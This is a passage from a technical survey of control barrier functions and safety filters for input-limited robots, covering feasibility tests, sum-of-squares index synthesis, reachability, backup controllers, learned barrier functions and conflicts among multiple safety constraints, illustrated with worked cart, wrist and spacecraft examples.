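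The results for the barrier chain fit the cart formula at 5 m/s but not at 2 m/s. At 5 m/s, the formula puts the largest workable gain at about 2.7, and collisions appear between gains of 2 and 3. At 2 m/s, a gain of 3 should need only 2.2 m/s² of braking, and the braking limit should not matter until the gain reaches about 6.8, but the robot collided in 31% of trials.

Above 2 m/s, the collision rate also barely changes with the speed limit, although the formula's peak demand grows in proportion to speed. The formula describes a single flat wall, whereas Kim's robot had to avoid ten obstacles in two dimensions. Among so many obstacles, the robot may rarely have reached the higher speed limits. If so, the agreement at 5 m/s could be a coincidence. Kim does not trace the causes of individual collisions.

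The 0% infeasibility rate at gain 3 and 2 m/s does not show that a permitted control existed throughout those runs, because the table may not count every run that became infeasible. Under the naive constraint, a robot heading straight for an obstacle at 5 m/s has no permitted control once it is within 9.9 cm, because full braking shortens the distance it travels over two steps by only 1 mm. The robot moves 5 cm per step, so it cannot cross this zone in a single step. Most of the runs that collided should therefore have become infeasible first, yet the table gives a rate of 0%. Perhaps runs that ended in a collision were not also counted as infeasible, or perhaps the program allowed harder braking than the robot could deliver.

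Kim notes that the settings without collisions do not prove the tuning valid either. With no collisions in 100 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Proving feasibility over a whole region

For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues show how to check feasibility for an entire region in advance. If the safety requirements and the gains of the barrier chain are also linear, each constraint takes the form ℓ·u + β(x) ≥ 0, where ℓ is a constant vector and β is a linear function of the state plus a constant. With a single input, every constraint is a lower or an upper limit on u. A permitted control exists exactly when the highest lower limit, including the actuator's own, is no greater than the lowest upper limit, again including the actuator's.

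Because these limits change linearly with the state, the feasible states form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. One can show that another region lies inside this polyhedron by solving a linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. If that region is also a polyhedron, and bounded, checking its corners is enough.

For the cart with gains λ1 and λ2, the constraint has a solution when

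(λ1 + λ2)|v| − λ1λ2p ≤ 5.

For the region p ≥ |v|/λ1 with approach speeds up to V, on a track of finite length, the critical corner is where |v| = V and p = V/λ1. Substituting these values gives λ1V ≤ 5. With λ1 = 2 per second, the filter is feasible throughout the region only if V is at most 2.5 m/s. Adjusting λ2 cannot change this limit because λ2 cancels out in the substitution.

Mousavi and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. They keep the earlier gains in the chain fixed, which fixes the safe region, and vary only the final gain. If some corner violates the condition regardless of the final gain, as in the cart example, the designer has to change something else. Otherwise, there is a smallest final gain that works, and every larger one works too. This result assumes a bounded region and the same final gain for every constraint.

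Mousavi and colleagues demonstrate the method on a double integrator with |u| ≤ 2 and five safety requirements. One of these is x1 + x2 + 1 ≥ 0, where x1 is position and x2 is velocity. With a gain of 1, the state (2, −2.8) lies in the original region, but meeting this requirement there takes u ≥ 2.6, which exceeds the input limit. The redesign halves the first gain for the two requirements on position alone, which removes this state from the region. The linear program then shows that any common final gain of at least 7/19 ≈ 0.37 is enough. They choose 0.4 and prove that, from any start in the smaller region, the filter has a solution at all times, because the region is forward invariant under the filter.

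*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) extends the single-input test to machines with disturbances and modelling errors. The filter tightens each constraint to cover the worst case within known error limits. Subtracting the highest lower limit on u from the lowest upper limit then gives a signed reserve. When it is negative, no control satisfies all the tightened constraints. For the cart at 5 m/s with a gain of 2 and an exact model, the reserve falls to about 1.3 m/s² at peak braking.

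Fikri also gives a test for a whole region, which compares the highest lower limit in the region with the lowest upper limit. The test is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since the two extremes may occur at different states. It also does not show that the machine stays in the region.

The simulated two-wheeled balancing robot had to stay within 8 cm of its starting position and within 0.25 rad of upright. A single wheel torque, limited to 1.18 N·m, controlled both position and tilt. Fikri tested 16 combinations of extreme modelling errors under a strong temporary push. With the linear model, the filter had a solution throughout all 16 runs, but in the worst case the reserve fell to 0.007 N·m, less than 1% of the torque limit.

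When the same controller was run on the nonlinear equations of motion, the constraints became infeasible in 8 of the 16 runs, 1.8 to 2.6 seconds after the start. The assumed error limits did not include the additional nonlinear terms. Under a milder push with a torque limit of 3 N·m, the smallest reserve was about 0.45 N·m and all 16 nonlinear runs remained feasible.

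## Building an energy function that always leaves a control

The previous section showed that the cart's index φ = −p − kv needs k ≥ 1.1 s for speeds up to 5 m/s and η = 0.5 m/s, because full braking gives φ̇ = |v| − 5k. With k = 1.1 s, the filter starts acting at 5.5 m when the cart is at top speed, although the cart can stop in 2.5 m.

The extra distance makes the approach slower. A cart that reaches the edge φ = 0 at 5 m/s and follows it takes 2.6 s to get from 5.5 m to 0.5 m. If it kept its speed until 2.5 m and then braked fully, it would take 1.15 s. The result also depends on the speed limit. If the nominal controller can accelerate the cart to 6 m/s far from the wall, k = 1.1 s is no longer enough, so something else has to cap the speed.

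A curved edge can recover the lost distance. The index of Zhao and colleagues has an adjustable exponent n, and for the cart, without margins, it becomes φ = −pⁿ − kv. Their design rule for η = 0 is

n(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n)/k ≤ a_max/v_max,

where a_max is the strongest available deceleration. With σ = d_min = 0 and v_max = 5 m/s, the rule gives these values for the cart (k has different units in each row):

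| Exponent n | Smallest k | Distance kept at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 m |
| 1 | 1 | 5 m |
| ½ | 0.32 | 2.5 m |

With n = ½, the edge is exactly the parabola of the viability kernel, but the proof of the rule assumes that the largest distance is the worst case, which is true only for n ≥ 1. With n = ½, a cart moving at 2 m/s, 10 cm from the wall, would have to brake at 10 m/s² to stop φ from rising. A cart inside this set can stay there, but outside it the index does not guarantee a control that stops φ from rising.

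### Safety index synthesis by sum-of-squares programming

Most machines are too complicated for this kind of algebra, because a permitted control has to exist at infinitely many states. *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* turns the requirement into a finite search. The method starts from the possible counterexamples, which are states on φ = 0 where no permitted control makes φ fall. If there are none, the index is valid.

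To prove that there are none, the method uses the Positivstellensatz, a theorem of algebraic geometry. Suppose that the refuting states are the solutions of polynomial inequalities γ1 ≥ 0, …, γN ≥ 0 and an equation ζ = 0. This set is empty exactly when some identity of the form

p0 + p1γ1 + … + pNγN + p12γ1γ2 + … + qζ + 1 = 0

holds for all values of the variables. Each p is a sum of squares of polynomials, and q can be any polynomial. It is easy to see why such an identity proves the set empty. At a refuting state, every term with a p would be at least zero and qζ would be zero, so the left side would be at least 1.

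The cart gives a small example. Let s be its approach speed and keep η = 0.5 m/s. A refuting state has to satisfy

γ1 = s − 5k + 0.5 ≥ 0 and γ2 = 5 − s ≥ 0.

When k = 1.2 s, γ1 + γ2 = −0.5, so 2γ1 + 2γ2 + 1 = 0. This identity proves that no speed up to 5 m/s is a counterexample to the index. In general, γ1 + γ2 = 5.5 − 5k, which is negative exactly when k is above 1.1 s.

For larger machines, a computer searches for the index constants and the multipliers together. To keep the search manageable, the method restricts p1, p2 and the later multipliers to non-negative numbers, and q to a real number. The identity then determines p0, which has to be a sum of squares. One can write p0 as yᵀQy, where y is a list of products of the variables, and p0 is a sum of squares if the symmetric matrix Q has no negative eigenvalues. This turns the search into a single nonlinear program. The restriction can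 make the search miss valid indices, but it does not weaken the proof for any index the search finds.

Robot models usually contain sines and cosines, which are not polynomials, so the method replaces sin θ and cos θ with new variables x1 and x2 and adds the equation x1² + x2² = 1. When the controls are limited, the best value of each input depends on the sign of its entry in Lgφ, so a machine with m inputs can need 2^m separate identities.

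The largest machine in the experiments was a planar arm with 14 joints, which had to keep its end away from a wall. The solver ran from 1,000 random starts for each arm. Between two joints and 14, the time to compute an index rose from 0.16 s to 0.42 s, and the share of starts that succeeded fell from 99.5% to 34.7%. Every index tested left a safe control available throughout the simulated runs, even when the nominal control pushed towards danger.

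These times are weak evidence about arms in general, because the model treated the joints as independent, so 14 joints needed 14 sets of conditions instead of 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Going from 2 to 6 joints added 0.04 s, but going from 10 to 14 added 0.12 s, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the growth in time as logarithmic.

The paper also tested a vehicle that steers and accelerates, whose top speed and maximum acceleration are both 1. The cart's rule for η = 0 requires k to be at least the top speed divided by the maximum deceleration, which is 1 for this vehicle. The smallest k the solver found was 1.0001.

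Chen and colleagues impose a stricter condition, the premise of their invariance theorem, which is that wherever φ ≥ 0, some control makes φ fall faster than η. Their version also allows input limits that change with the state, such as an acceleration limit that shrinks near top speed. The computation required grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of inequalities that describe the state space. For a steered robot with four state variables, the search took about 25 s and gave k = 0.01 s.

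That value is small because the robot in this test could change from any permitted speed to any other within one 0.01 s time step. It is almost a velocity-controlled robot, so the test is little evidence about machines with weak brakes. The printed conditions also have no exact solution, because, as explained earlier, φ can't fall at the required rate when the robot stands still inside the minimum distance, at right angles to the obstacle. In the simulations the robot always reached the safe set and never left it, but the proof of return doesn't cover this state.

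### Computing the viability kernel

Sum-of-squares synthesis tunes an index whose form the designer has already chosen. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set directly, using a value function:

V(x) = the minimum over all control signals of the maximum of φ0(x(t)) over time.

V is the highest value that φ0 will reach if the machine is controlled to keep that peak as low as possible. The viability kernel is therefore the set of states where V ≤ 0. For the cart, V is the stopping-distance function from the previous section, which equals v²/10 − p while the cart approaches the wall.

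For other machines, a computer usually finds V on a grid of states. It starts with V = φ0, which is correct for a horizon of zero, and works backwards in short time steps. At each grid state, the new V is the larger of φ0 at that state and the lowest old V that the machine can reach in one step. To include disturbances, the computer uses the worst disturbance at each step.

The main obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 values per variable, the cart's grid has 10,000 points, but the grid for a machine with six state variables has 10¹². *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated its version on a double integrator and on a simple car model, which usually has three state variables.

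A filter that never lets V rise would make an approaching cart brake fully, even a kilometre from the wall. Engineers therefore often switch to the safe control only when V is close to zero, which makes the motion jerky. A filter can instead apply the barrier rule to V. At every state in the kernel where V has a gradient, some control gives V̇ ≤ 0, so V satisfies the rule for every α.

Choi and colleagues instead build the barrier rule into the value function. In terms of φ0, their barrier-value function is

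B(x) = the minimum over all control signals of the maximum of e^(γt)φ0(x(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

φ0 is negative in safe states, so the growing factor e^(γt) allows it to rise towards zero at a limited rate without raising the maximum. If some control can keep φ0(x(t)) below φ0(x)e^(−γt), then B(x) = φ0(x). With γ = 0, B is the ordinary value function. For every γ, the set B ≤ 0 contains exactly the states from which the machine can stay safe for the time T. Inside this set, the input limits always leave a control that satisfies the barrier rule for B, even under the worst disturbance.

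Suppose the cart approaches the wall at 2 m/s, with γ = 2 per second and a long horizon. While the cart is at least 1 m from the wall, B equals −p and the filter does nothing. Closer than that, B is greater than −p, and the equation that defines B makes −γB the lowest rate of change of B that any control can achieve. Full braking is then the only permitted control, so the filter still switches abruptly, although Choi and colleagues describe their controller as less jerky than switching near V = 0. The barrier rule with λ = 2 applied to V would start braking at 1.4 m and increase the braking smoothly.

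A finite horizon can also miss a crash that is already unavoidable. The earlier cart, 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, can avoid the wall for at most 1.1 s, so a horizon of 1 s would count it as safe.

### Energy functions with kinks

Value functions often have kinks, where the gradient in the barrier rule does not exist. In a corridor with a wall at each end, for example, φ may be the larger of two functions, one for each wall. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert, 2025) extends the rule to kinks by requiring it to hold with the gradient of every smooth function that touches φ from below at that point.

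They prove that the functions that pass this test are exactly the barrier-value functions that do not change with time. These are also exactly the continuous functions with the property that makes barrier functions useful, which is roughly that from every state strictly inside the set, some control signal keeps φ from approaching zero faster than α allows.

The minimum of two such functions is another such function, and its safe set is the union of theirs. Where the two functions cross, the minimum has a kink that points upwards. No smooth function can touch this kink from below, so the definition imposes no condition there.

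The theorem guarantees that a control signal exists, but not that a Lipschitz feedback controller does. Hirsch and colleagues give the example ẋ = u, where u can only be −1 or +1 and the safe set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The function φ = x² − 1 is a valid barrier function, and the state can stay inside the set by switching between the two controls. But the only Lipschitz controllers are the two constant ones, and both drive the state out of the set.

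### Input-constrained barrier functions

Agrawal and Panagou proposed input-constrained barrier functions in 2021 as a way to shrink an invalid set until it becomes valid. The designer starts with a candidate φ1 and defines

φ2 = the maximum over u in U of φ̇1 + α(φ1).

The set φ2 ≤ 0 contains the states where every permitted control satisfies the barrier rule for φ1. The filter then only has to enforce the rule for φ2. If some states in the smaller set still lack a suitable control, the designer can repeat the step.

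For example, φ1 = −v − 2p describes the same set as the cart's index with k = 0.5 s, which is invalid at 5 m/s. With α(φ) = 2φ, the worst control is full acceleration towards the wall, which gives φ2 = 5 − 4v − 4p. In the new set, the cart is at least 1.25 + |v| metres from the wall. On the set's edge, φ̇2 = 4(|v| − u), so full braking stops φ2 from increasing at speeds up to 5 m/s.

This keeps the full guarantee, but the cart must now stay at least 6.25 m away at 5 m/s, and it can never come closer than 1.25 m. Increasing k to 1 s works better here. This method also still requires the designer to prove that the last function in the chain leaves a control at every state of the final set.

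### Backup controllers

A backup controller is a fixed emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that leads to a small set where the machine is known to be safe. At each update, the filter simulates the manoeuvre from the current state over a horizon T. The state belongs to the safe set if the simulated motion meets the specification throughout and ends in the small set. This larger set is control invariant, because the machine can always carry out the manoeuvre.

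With full braking as the backup and T = 1 s, the cart's safe set is exactly the viability kernel for speeds up to 5 m/s, and computing it doesn't require a grid. The size of the set depends on how good the backup manoeuvre is. If the backup braked at only 2.5 m/s², the cart would need 5 m and a horizon of 2 s to stop from 5 m/s.

The filter acts before the manoeuvre becomes necessary. It computes how the current control would change each simulated future state, and applies the barrier rule at a series of points along the simulated motion and at its end. This gives one linear constraint on u per point. The calculation requires a differentiable backup controller, so the cart would have to release its brakes smoothly as it stops.

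The guarantee depends on what happens between the sampled points. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) assume in *SafeSpace* that motion between safe samples is also safe, and that the sampled set is still control invariant. They note that earlier work avoids this assumption by adding a margin to each constraint.

The paper's main contribution is to combine several backup controllers. A car may be able to avoid an obstacle by braking in some states and by swerving in others. The union of the two safe sets is control invariant, since the car can always use whichever manoeuvre works. A filter that enforced the constraints of both manoeuvres everywhere would lose this advantage.

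Ong and colleagues solve this with an extra variable ω ≥ 0, which the quadratic program chooses together with u. In the simpler case of known sets with energy functions φ1, φ2 and so on, let φ be the smallest of the φj. The constraints are

φ̇j ≤ −α(φj) + ω·ρ(φj − φ),

where ρ is zero at zero and positive elsewhere. For the function with the lowest value, the last term vanishes and the barrier rule applies in full. A larger ω relaxes the constraints for the other functions. They prove that this filter is continuous and keeps the union invariant, provided that wherever safe sets overlap, one control satisfies the barrier rule for all of them. The version for backup controllers needs a similar condition.

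In one simulation, a satellite with weak actuators had to keep its heat shield within 80° of a given direction. It could follow a commanded path up to the edge of the permitted region with five backup attitudes, but not with only one. In a second simulation, a spacecraft orbited the asteroid Bennu outside a debris field, with a maximum thrust acceleration of 0.00025 m/s² in each direction. This simulation used four state variables, four backup orbits and a horizon of 5,000 s. Filters with and without backup controllers all kept the spacecraft safe, but it followed the desired orbit most closely when the filter had several.

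### Relaxing the decay rate online

The optimal-decay barrier function, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes the rule to

φ̇ ≤ −ωλφ,

and lets the quadratic program choose ω along with u, with a penalty for moving ω away from a preferred value. Strictly inside the safe set, −φ is positive, so a large enough ω makes any control acceptable and the program always has a solution. On the boundary, ω has no effect and the rule is still φ̇ ≤ 0.

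Choi and colleagues say that relaxing λ gives pointwise feasibility but not persistent feasibility, whereas Ong and colleagues say that such relaxations preserve safety. Both can be right, because relaxing λ removes representational infeasibility but not intrinsic infeasibility. If the set φ ≤ 0 is control invariant and φ has a nonzero gradient on the boundary, the safety guarantee holds as long as the resulting controller is regular enough for the invariance theorem. If the set is not control invariant, the relaxed program can have a solution at every interior state but none on the boundary.

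The cart with k = 0.5 s shows the second case. At 3 m from the wall and 5 m/s, φ = −0.5, and the ordinary rule with λ = 2 requires 8 m/s² of braking. With ω = 2.5, the relaxed rule requires only 5 m/s², which the cart can deliver. But even under full braking, φ reaches zero after 0.28 s, when the cart is still moving at 3.6 m/s. The rule then requires 7.2 m/s² of braking for any ω.

An ordinary slack variable gives an even weaker guarantee. It changes the rule to φ̇ ≤ −λφ + δ, with a penalty on δ. Since δ need not be zero at φ = 0, the program can choose a control that takes the state across the boundary even when a safe control exists.

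### Learned energy functions

A neural network can represent φ when no simple formula fits the machine. Training typically minimises a loss that penalises high φ at states labelled safe, low φ at states labelled unsafe, and violations of the barrier rule. To measure a violation, the training program computes the lowest φ̇ that the input limits allow at each sampled state and takes the amount by which it exceeds −α(φ). Some methods also search for states that violate the rule and add them to the training data.

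Low loss on the sampled states does not prove that the states between them have a suitable control. If k = 1.05 s in the cart's index, η = 0.5 m/s and the fastest sampled approach is 4.7 m/s, a permitted control meets the bound at every sample, but none does at approach speeds above 4.75 m/s.

A designer can close such gaps by requiring a margin at each sample. Full braking gives φ̇ = |v| − 5k, which changes by 1 m/s for every 1 m/s change in speed. If the samples from 0 to 5 m/s are 0.1 m/s apart, no speed in that range is more than 0.05 m/s from a sample. A margin of 0.05 m/s at every sample therefore covers the whole range, and raises the required k from 1.1 to 1.11 s. This takes 51 samples in one dimension, but about 18 billion in six dimensions at the same density.

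Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, use the idea more efficiently. Each of their data points records one step of a discrete-time system as a state, a control and the next state. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with the sampled states as corners. The energy function is linear on each triangle, so a neural network with ReLU activations can represent it. They find the function's values at the corners directly by solving an optimisation program.

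At every corner x of triangle i, some sampled control has to satisfy

φ(next) − γᵢφ(x) + bLcᵢ < 0,

where γᵢ ≥ 0 is a constant for the triangle, b limits the slope of φ, L limits how fast the next state can change with the current state and control, and cᵢ is the size of the triangle, including the differences between the controls at its corners.

Every state in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and the proof averages the corners' controls with the same weights. The next state is then within Lcᵢ of the next state from each corner, so φ is at most bLcᵢ higher there than at the corner's next state. The margin covers this difference, so the condition holds throughout the triangle. If φ(x) ≤ 0, then φ(next) ≤ 0. The guarantee therefore covers every state in the set, not just the samples, and the data only need to be dense where the margin is hard to achieve.

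The method needs a known value for L, and the guarantee fails if this value is too low. The margin also requires every boundary state to have a control that moves it strictly inside the set. The cart's kernel fails this requirement because full braking only keeps the cart on the kernel's curved edge, so the method can find only a smaller set. The optimisation problem is non-convex, and the search may return an empty safe set.

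The examples have only two state variables. For a linear system with a control input, the learned set was nearly as large as possible. Dividing the space into triangles becomes difficult above about six dimensions, although Strong and colleagues cite recent methods that can handle up to 17.

### Filtering a learned policy with a black-box model

The implicit safe set algorithm of Zhao and colleagues still uses a hand-designed index, but instead of equations of motion it needs only a simulator that takes a state and a control and returns the next state. The designer chooses the index offline with the rule for k, n and σ given above, which requires only the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. The rule assumes a mobile robot in a plane, with at most one obstacle at a time having φ ≥ 0 ("When several safety constraints conflict" covers crowded scenes).

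Without Lfφ and Lgφ, the filter cannot use the projection formula. If the simulator shows that u0 is unsafe, the algorithm searches outwards from u0 in several random directions. In each direction, it doubles the step until it finds a safe control or reaches the input limits. If it finds a safe control, it then repeatedly halves the gap between the last unsafe control and the first safe one. Of the safe controls it finds, it uses the one nearest to u0.

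Suppose the cart with k = 0.5 s is on φ = 0 at 2 m/s and must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and that u0 = 0. With a first step of 0.15 m/s², the search tries 0.15, 0.45, 1.05, 2.25 and 4.65. The last value is safe, and eight halvings locate the 4 m/s² boundary to within 0.01 m/s². With a first step of 0.1 m/s², the search goes from 3.1 to 6.3. That exceeds the braking limit, so the search discards this direction.

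If every direction fails, the algorithm tries finer and finer grids of controls until it finds a safe one, then searches along the line between that control and u0. Zhao and colleagues prove that this second phase always succeeds if the safe controls contain a small cube. When only one control is safe, as on the edge of the cart's kernel, a grid can miss it. A designer should therefore choose k slightly larger than the rule requires.

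Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on robots learning simulated navigation tasks in Safety Gym. They report no safety violations and about 95% of the reward of leading safe reinforcement learning methods, with a spread of 9 percentage points. The guarantee applies to the simulator. If the filter uses a neural network trained to predict the robot's motion, the real robot's safety depends on how accurate those predictions are.

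### A barrier function as a training reward

A designer can penalise violations of the barrier rule during training instead of filtering the policy's actions. In Kim's crowd-navigation test, described in the previous section, such a penalty lowered the collision rate among 20 obstacles from 19.4% to 15.6%.

With 500 runs per policy, the standard error of this difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Kim also trained only one policy of each kind, and two training runs with the same reward can produce different policies.

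The barrier reward does not guarantee safety, however low the collision rate is. It discourages unsafe actions during training, but the trained policy can still choose them, particularly if a risky path earns enough reward for reaching the goal. Kim calls such a policy "safety-informed". A safety filter instead removes the actions that violate its constraint.

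## When several safety constraints conflict

A robot with several things to avoid usually needs one energy function for each, and its control has to satisfy all the resulting constraints at once. There may be no such control, even if many controls satisfy each constraint separately. Stronger actuators do not always help, because two constraints can require opposite motions.

### A wrist between two shelves

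Chen and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that reaches between two parallel planes, such as the shelves of a cabinet. The wrist must stay at least d_min from each shelf, and the filter sets its velocity directly. Let d1 and d2 be the distances to the two shelves, and let v be the wrist's speed away from shelf 1 and towards shelf 2. Then

φ1 = d_min − d1, with φ̇1 = −v,
φ2 = d_min − d2, with φ̇2 = v.

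Suppose d_min is 5 cm and d1 + d2, the free space around the wrist, is 8 cm. Midway between the shelves, the wrist is 4 cm from each, so both energy functions are positive. The safe set algorithm with η = 0.5 m/s then requires v ≥ 0.5 m/s and v ≤ −0.5 m/s. The wrist can easily meet either requirement alone, but no velocity meets both.

The wrist could escape by sliding out parallel to the shelves. But the constraints rule this out because they require d1 and d2 to grow immediately, and sliding leaves both distances unchanged at first.

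Chen and colleagues describe the conflict for gaps narrower than d_min, but it also occurs in wider ones. Both constraints are active somewhere between the shelves whenever the gap is at most 2d_min (10 cm here).

The barrier rule requires v ≥ λ(d_min − d1) and v ≤ λ(d2 − d_min). Some v satisfies both exactly when d1 + d2 ≥ 2d_min, whatever the gain λ. The two constraints therefore never conflict in a gap of 10 cm or more, but they conflict everywhere in a narrower gap because no position between the shelves meets the requirement.

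Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, prove a general version for upper and lower limits on several quantities, such as position coordinates. If the controls can steer every quantity independently and each upper limit is above its lower limit, the barrier constraints have a common solution. The proof uses the same gains for both limits on a quantity and assumes unlimited inputs.

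For the cart on a 10 m track with a wall at each end, the two barrier chains require

−(λ1 + λ2)v − λ1λ2p ≤ u ≤ −(λ1 + λ2)v + λ1λ2(10 − p).

The two limits on u are always 10λ1λ2 apart, so some u always satisfies both. The whole permitted range can lie beyond the 5 m/s² that the cart can deliver, but then the cart could not satisfy one of the constraints even by itself.

### The test for an empty intersection

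Every constraint has the form aᵢ·u ≤ bᵢ, where aᵢ = Lgφᵢ and bᵢ is the bound ξᵢ minus Lfφᵢ. Each one permits a half-space of controls. If the inputs have no limits, the half-spaces have no point in common exactly when there are weights wᵢ ≥ 0 with

Σwᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σwᵢbᵢ < 0.

This is a form of Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities. Such weights prove a conflict because multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results removes u and leaves 0 ≤ Σwᵢbᵢ, which is false. For the wrist, the constraints are −v ≤ −0.5 and v ≤ −0.5, and weights of 1 give 0 ≤ −1. The lemma also guarantees that every conflict has such weights, which is harder to prove.

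Safety constraints can conflict even when every pair of them is compatible, so checking them in pairs is not enough. Suppose three obstacles surround a robot on a flat floor, 120° apart, and the robot must retreat from each at 0.5 m/s or more. It can satisfy any two of these constraints by moving towards the third obstacle at 1 m/s. It cannot satisfy all three, because the unit vectors pointing away from the obstacles add up to zero. By Helly's theorem on convex sets, if the constraints on a robot with m inputs conflict, then some group of at most m + 1 of them conflicts. For a humanoid with 17 joints, that means checking groups of up to 18 constraints.

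Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, combine conflicts and input limits in a single number:

margin = the maximum over u in U of the smallest bᵢ − aᵢ·u,

with every aᵢ scaled to length 1. The margin is negative exactly when no permitted control satisfies all the constraints. If each input lies between −u_max and u_max, the margin also equals the smallest value of

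Σwᵢbᵢ + u_max‖Σwᵢaᵢ‖₁

over all non-negative weights that add up to 1, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The second term is the most that the actuators can contribute to the weighted combination. As u_max grows, only combinations with Σwᵢaᵢ = 0 can stay negative, which brings back the test for unlimited inputs. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) gives a similar test for a limit on the length of the whole vector u.

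A robot driving into a corner shows how input limits and conflicts between constraints interact. In *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, Breeden and Panagou (2022) use a robot whose position (x, y) must satisfy x + cy ≤ 0 and x − cy ≤ 0. Suppose c = 0.75 and the robot, which can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² along each axis, is moving at 5 m/s along the centre line towards the corner at (0, 0).

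To avoid one wall, the robot can brake and swerve together. This slows its approach to the wall, measured by x + 0.75y, at 8.75 m/s², so it needs 1.43 m. Avoiding the other wall requires the opposite swerve. To avoid both, the robot can only brake along the centre line at 5 m/s², which takes 2.5 m. If it is between 1.43 and 2.5 m from the corner, it can avoid either wall but not both.

### Inherent, method and kinematic infeasibility

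For humanoids in cluttered spaces, Chen and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a filter may find no control. One is inherent infeasibility, where a collision is physically unavoidable, for example because an obstacle is moving towards the base of a humanoid that other obstacles already prevent from moving. No choice of energy functions helps in that case.

The wrist between the shelves is a case of method infeasibility, in which a safe motion exists but the constraints exclude it. An exact filter that started with the wrist outside would have kept it out of the 8 cm gap. The conflict arises if a shelf moves, a large time step carries the wrist inside, or the wrist is already there when the filter starts. A designer who knew about this gap could reduce d_min to 3 cm, but Chen and colleagues point out that such redesigns do not generalise, because nobody knows every arrangement of obstacles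 in advance.

Kinematic infeasibility comes from the geometry of the limbs. The same joint speed moves an outstretched hand faster than one held close to the shoulder. If a shoulder joint can turn at 1 radian per second, a hand 60 cm away moves at up to 0.6 m/s and can meet a requirement of η = 0.5 m/s. At 30 cm it reaches only 0.3 m/s, so it cannot meet the same requirement. Like the failures in "When input limits leave no safe control", this can happen with a single constraint. A smaller η for the whole robot would make the constraint feasible, but the robot would then respond too weakly to other hazards.

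### How the activation rule affects conflicts

The safe set algorithm constrains only the pairs of robot part and obstacle with φ ≥ 0. Whether this leads to fewer conflicts than the barrier rule depends on whether the obstacles move.

A velocity-controlled robot in the safe set among fixed obstacles can satisfy every barrier constraint by standing still. The safe set algorithm's constraints can conflict even in this case. In a gap of exactly 10 cm, a wrist in the middle has φ1 = φ2 = 0. The barrier rule permits v = 0, but the safe set algorithm still requires the wrist to move away from both shelves at 0.5 m/s.

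The barrier rule fails everywhere in the 8 cm gap, but the safe set algorithm fails only where the wrist is within 5 cm of both shelves, which is a 2 cm band in the middle. Elsewhere in the gap, only the nearer shelf's constraint is active, but it drives the wrist into the band.

The safe set algorithm can have an advantage when obstacles move. Suppose a person walks at 1.5 m/s towards a robot with a wall behind it. The robot is at its minimum distance from the person and 1 m short of its minimum distance from the wall. Under the barrier rule with λ = 1 per second, it must retreat at 1.5 m/s or more but may approach the wall at no more than 1 m/s, so no control satisfies both constraints.

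The safe set algorithm does not yet constrain the motion towards the wall. With η = 0.5 m/s, it makes the robot retreat at 2 m/s, if the robot can move that fast. After half a second, the wall's constraint becomes active and conflicts with the person's. The delay helps if the person stops or turns away before then. Otherwise, the barrier rule has only detected the same conflict earlier. A larger gain also delays the conflict. With λ = 2, it begins when the robot has 0.75 m of margin left.

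This fits the explanation given earlier for the barrier rule's slightly higher collision rate in crowds.

### Certifying several functions together

Energy functions that are each proven valid separately can still conflict, as the corner example showed. Breeden and Panagou give a condition under which separate design is enough. They call two functions non-interfering if Lgφ1·Lgφ2 ≥ 0 at every state, which means that a correction directly against one gradient never raises the other function. The designer also has to assume weaker actuators than the robot has, to leave some capacity for combining the corrections.

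In the corner, Lgφ1 and Lgφ2 are parallel to (1, 0.75) and (1, −0.75), so their dot product is positive. The theorem then lets the designer handle each wall separately as long as the assumed accelerations satisfy |u1| + |u2| ≤ 4.14 m/s². Within the real limits of 5 m/s² per axis, some control always satisfies both constraints. At 5 m/s, the robot must now keep 3.0 m away from the corner, although it needs only 2.5 m to stop.

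In a corner sharper than a right angle, the barrier functions interfere and the theorem does not apply. Breeden and Panagou then search for states where no control works, group them into clusters, and add a new barrier function to exclude each cluster. They repeat this until no such states remain, though the procedure may not terminate. The search can skip states that lie on fewer than two boundaries, which reduces computation but leaves possible conflicts inside the set. The filter therefore also has to choose its decay rates online, as in the optimal-decay method.

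One test of the procedure used a satellite whose instrument must not point in two forbidden directions. The satellite's state has seven numbers, four for orientation and three for rotation. The procedure added two barrier functions and took 1,052 seconds. With sampling ten times coarser, it took 0.30 seconds.

In *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2022) cover the safe set with small cubes. At the centre of each cube, a linear program finds the control that satisfies all the constraints by the largest margin. Bounds on how fast the constraints change with the state then determine how far from the centre this control still works. If that region does not cover the cube, the algorithm divides the rest into smaller cubes. When the algorithm finishes, its answer is exact, and it is certain to finish if the constraints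 are compatible everywhere with some margin.

The example has two state variables, two inputs and a ring-shaped safe set between two ellipses. With inputs limited to ±3, the algorithm took 169 seconds to confirm that the constraints were compatible. None of the first 200 squares passed, but 3,204 of the next 4,869 did. With inputs limited to ±2, the algorithm took 23 seconds to find a state with no permitted control.

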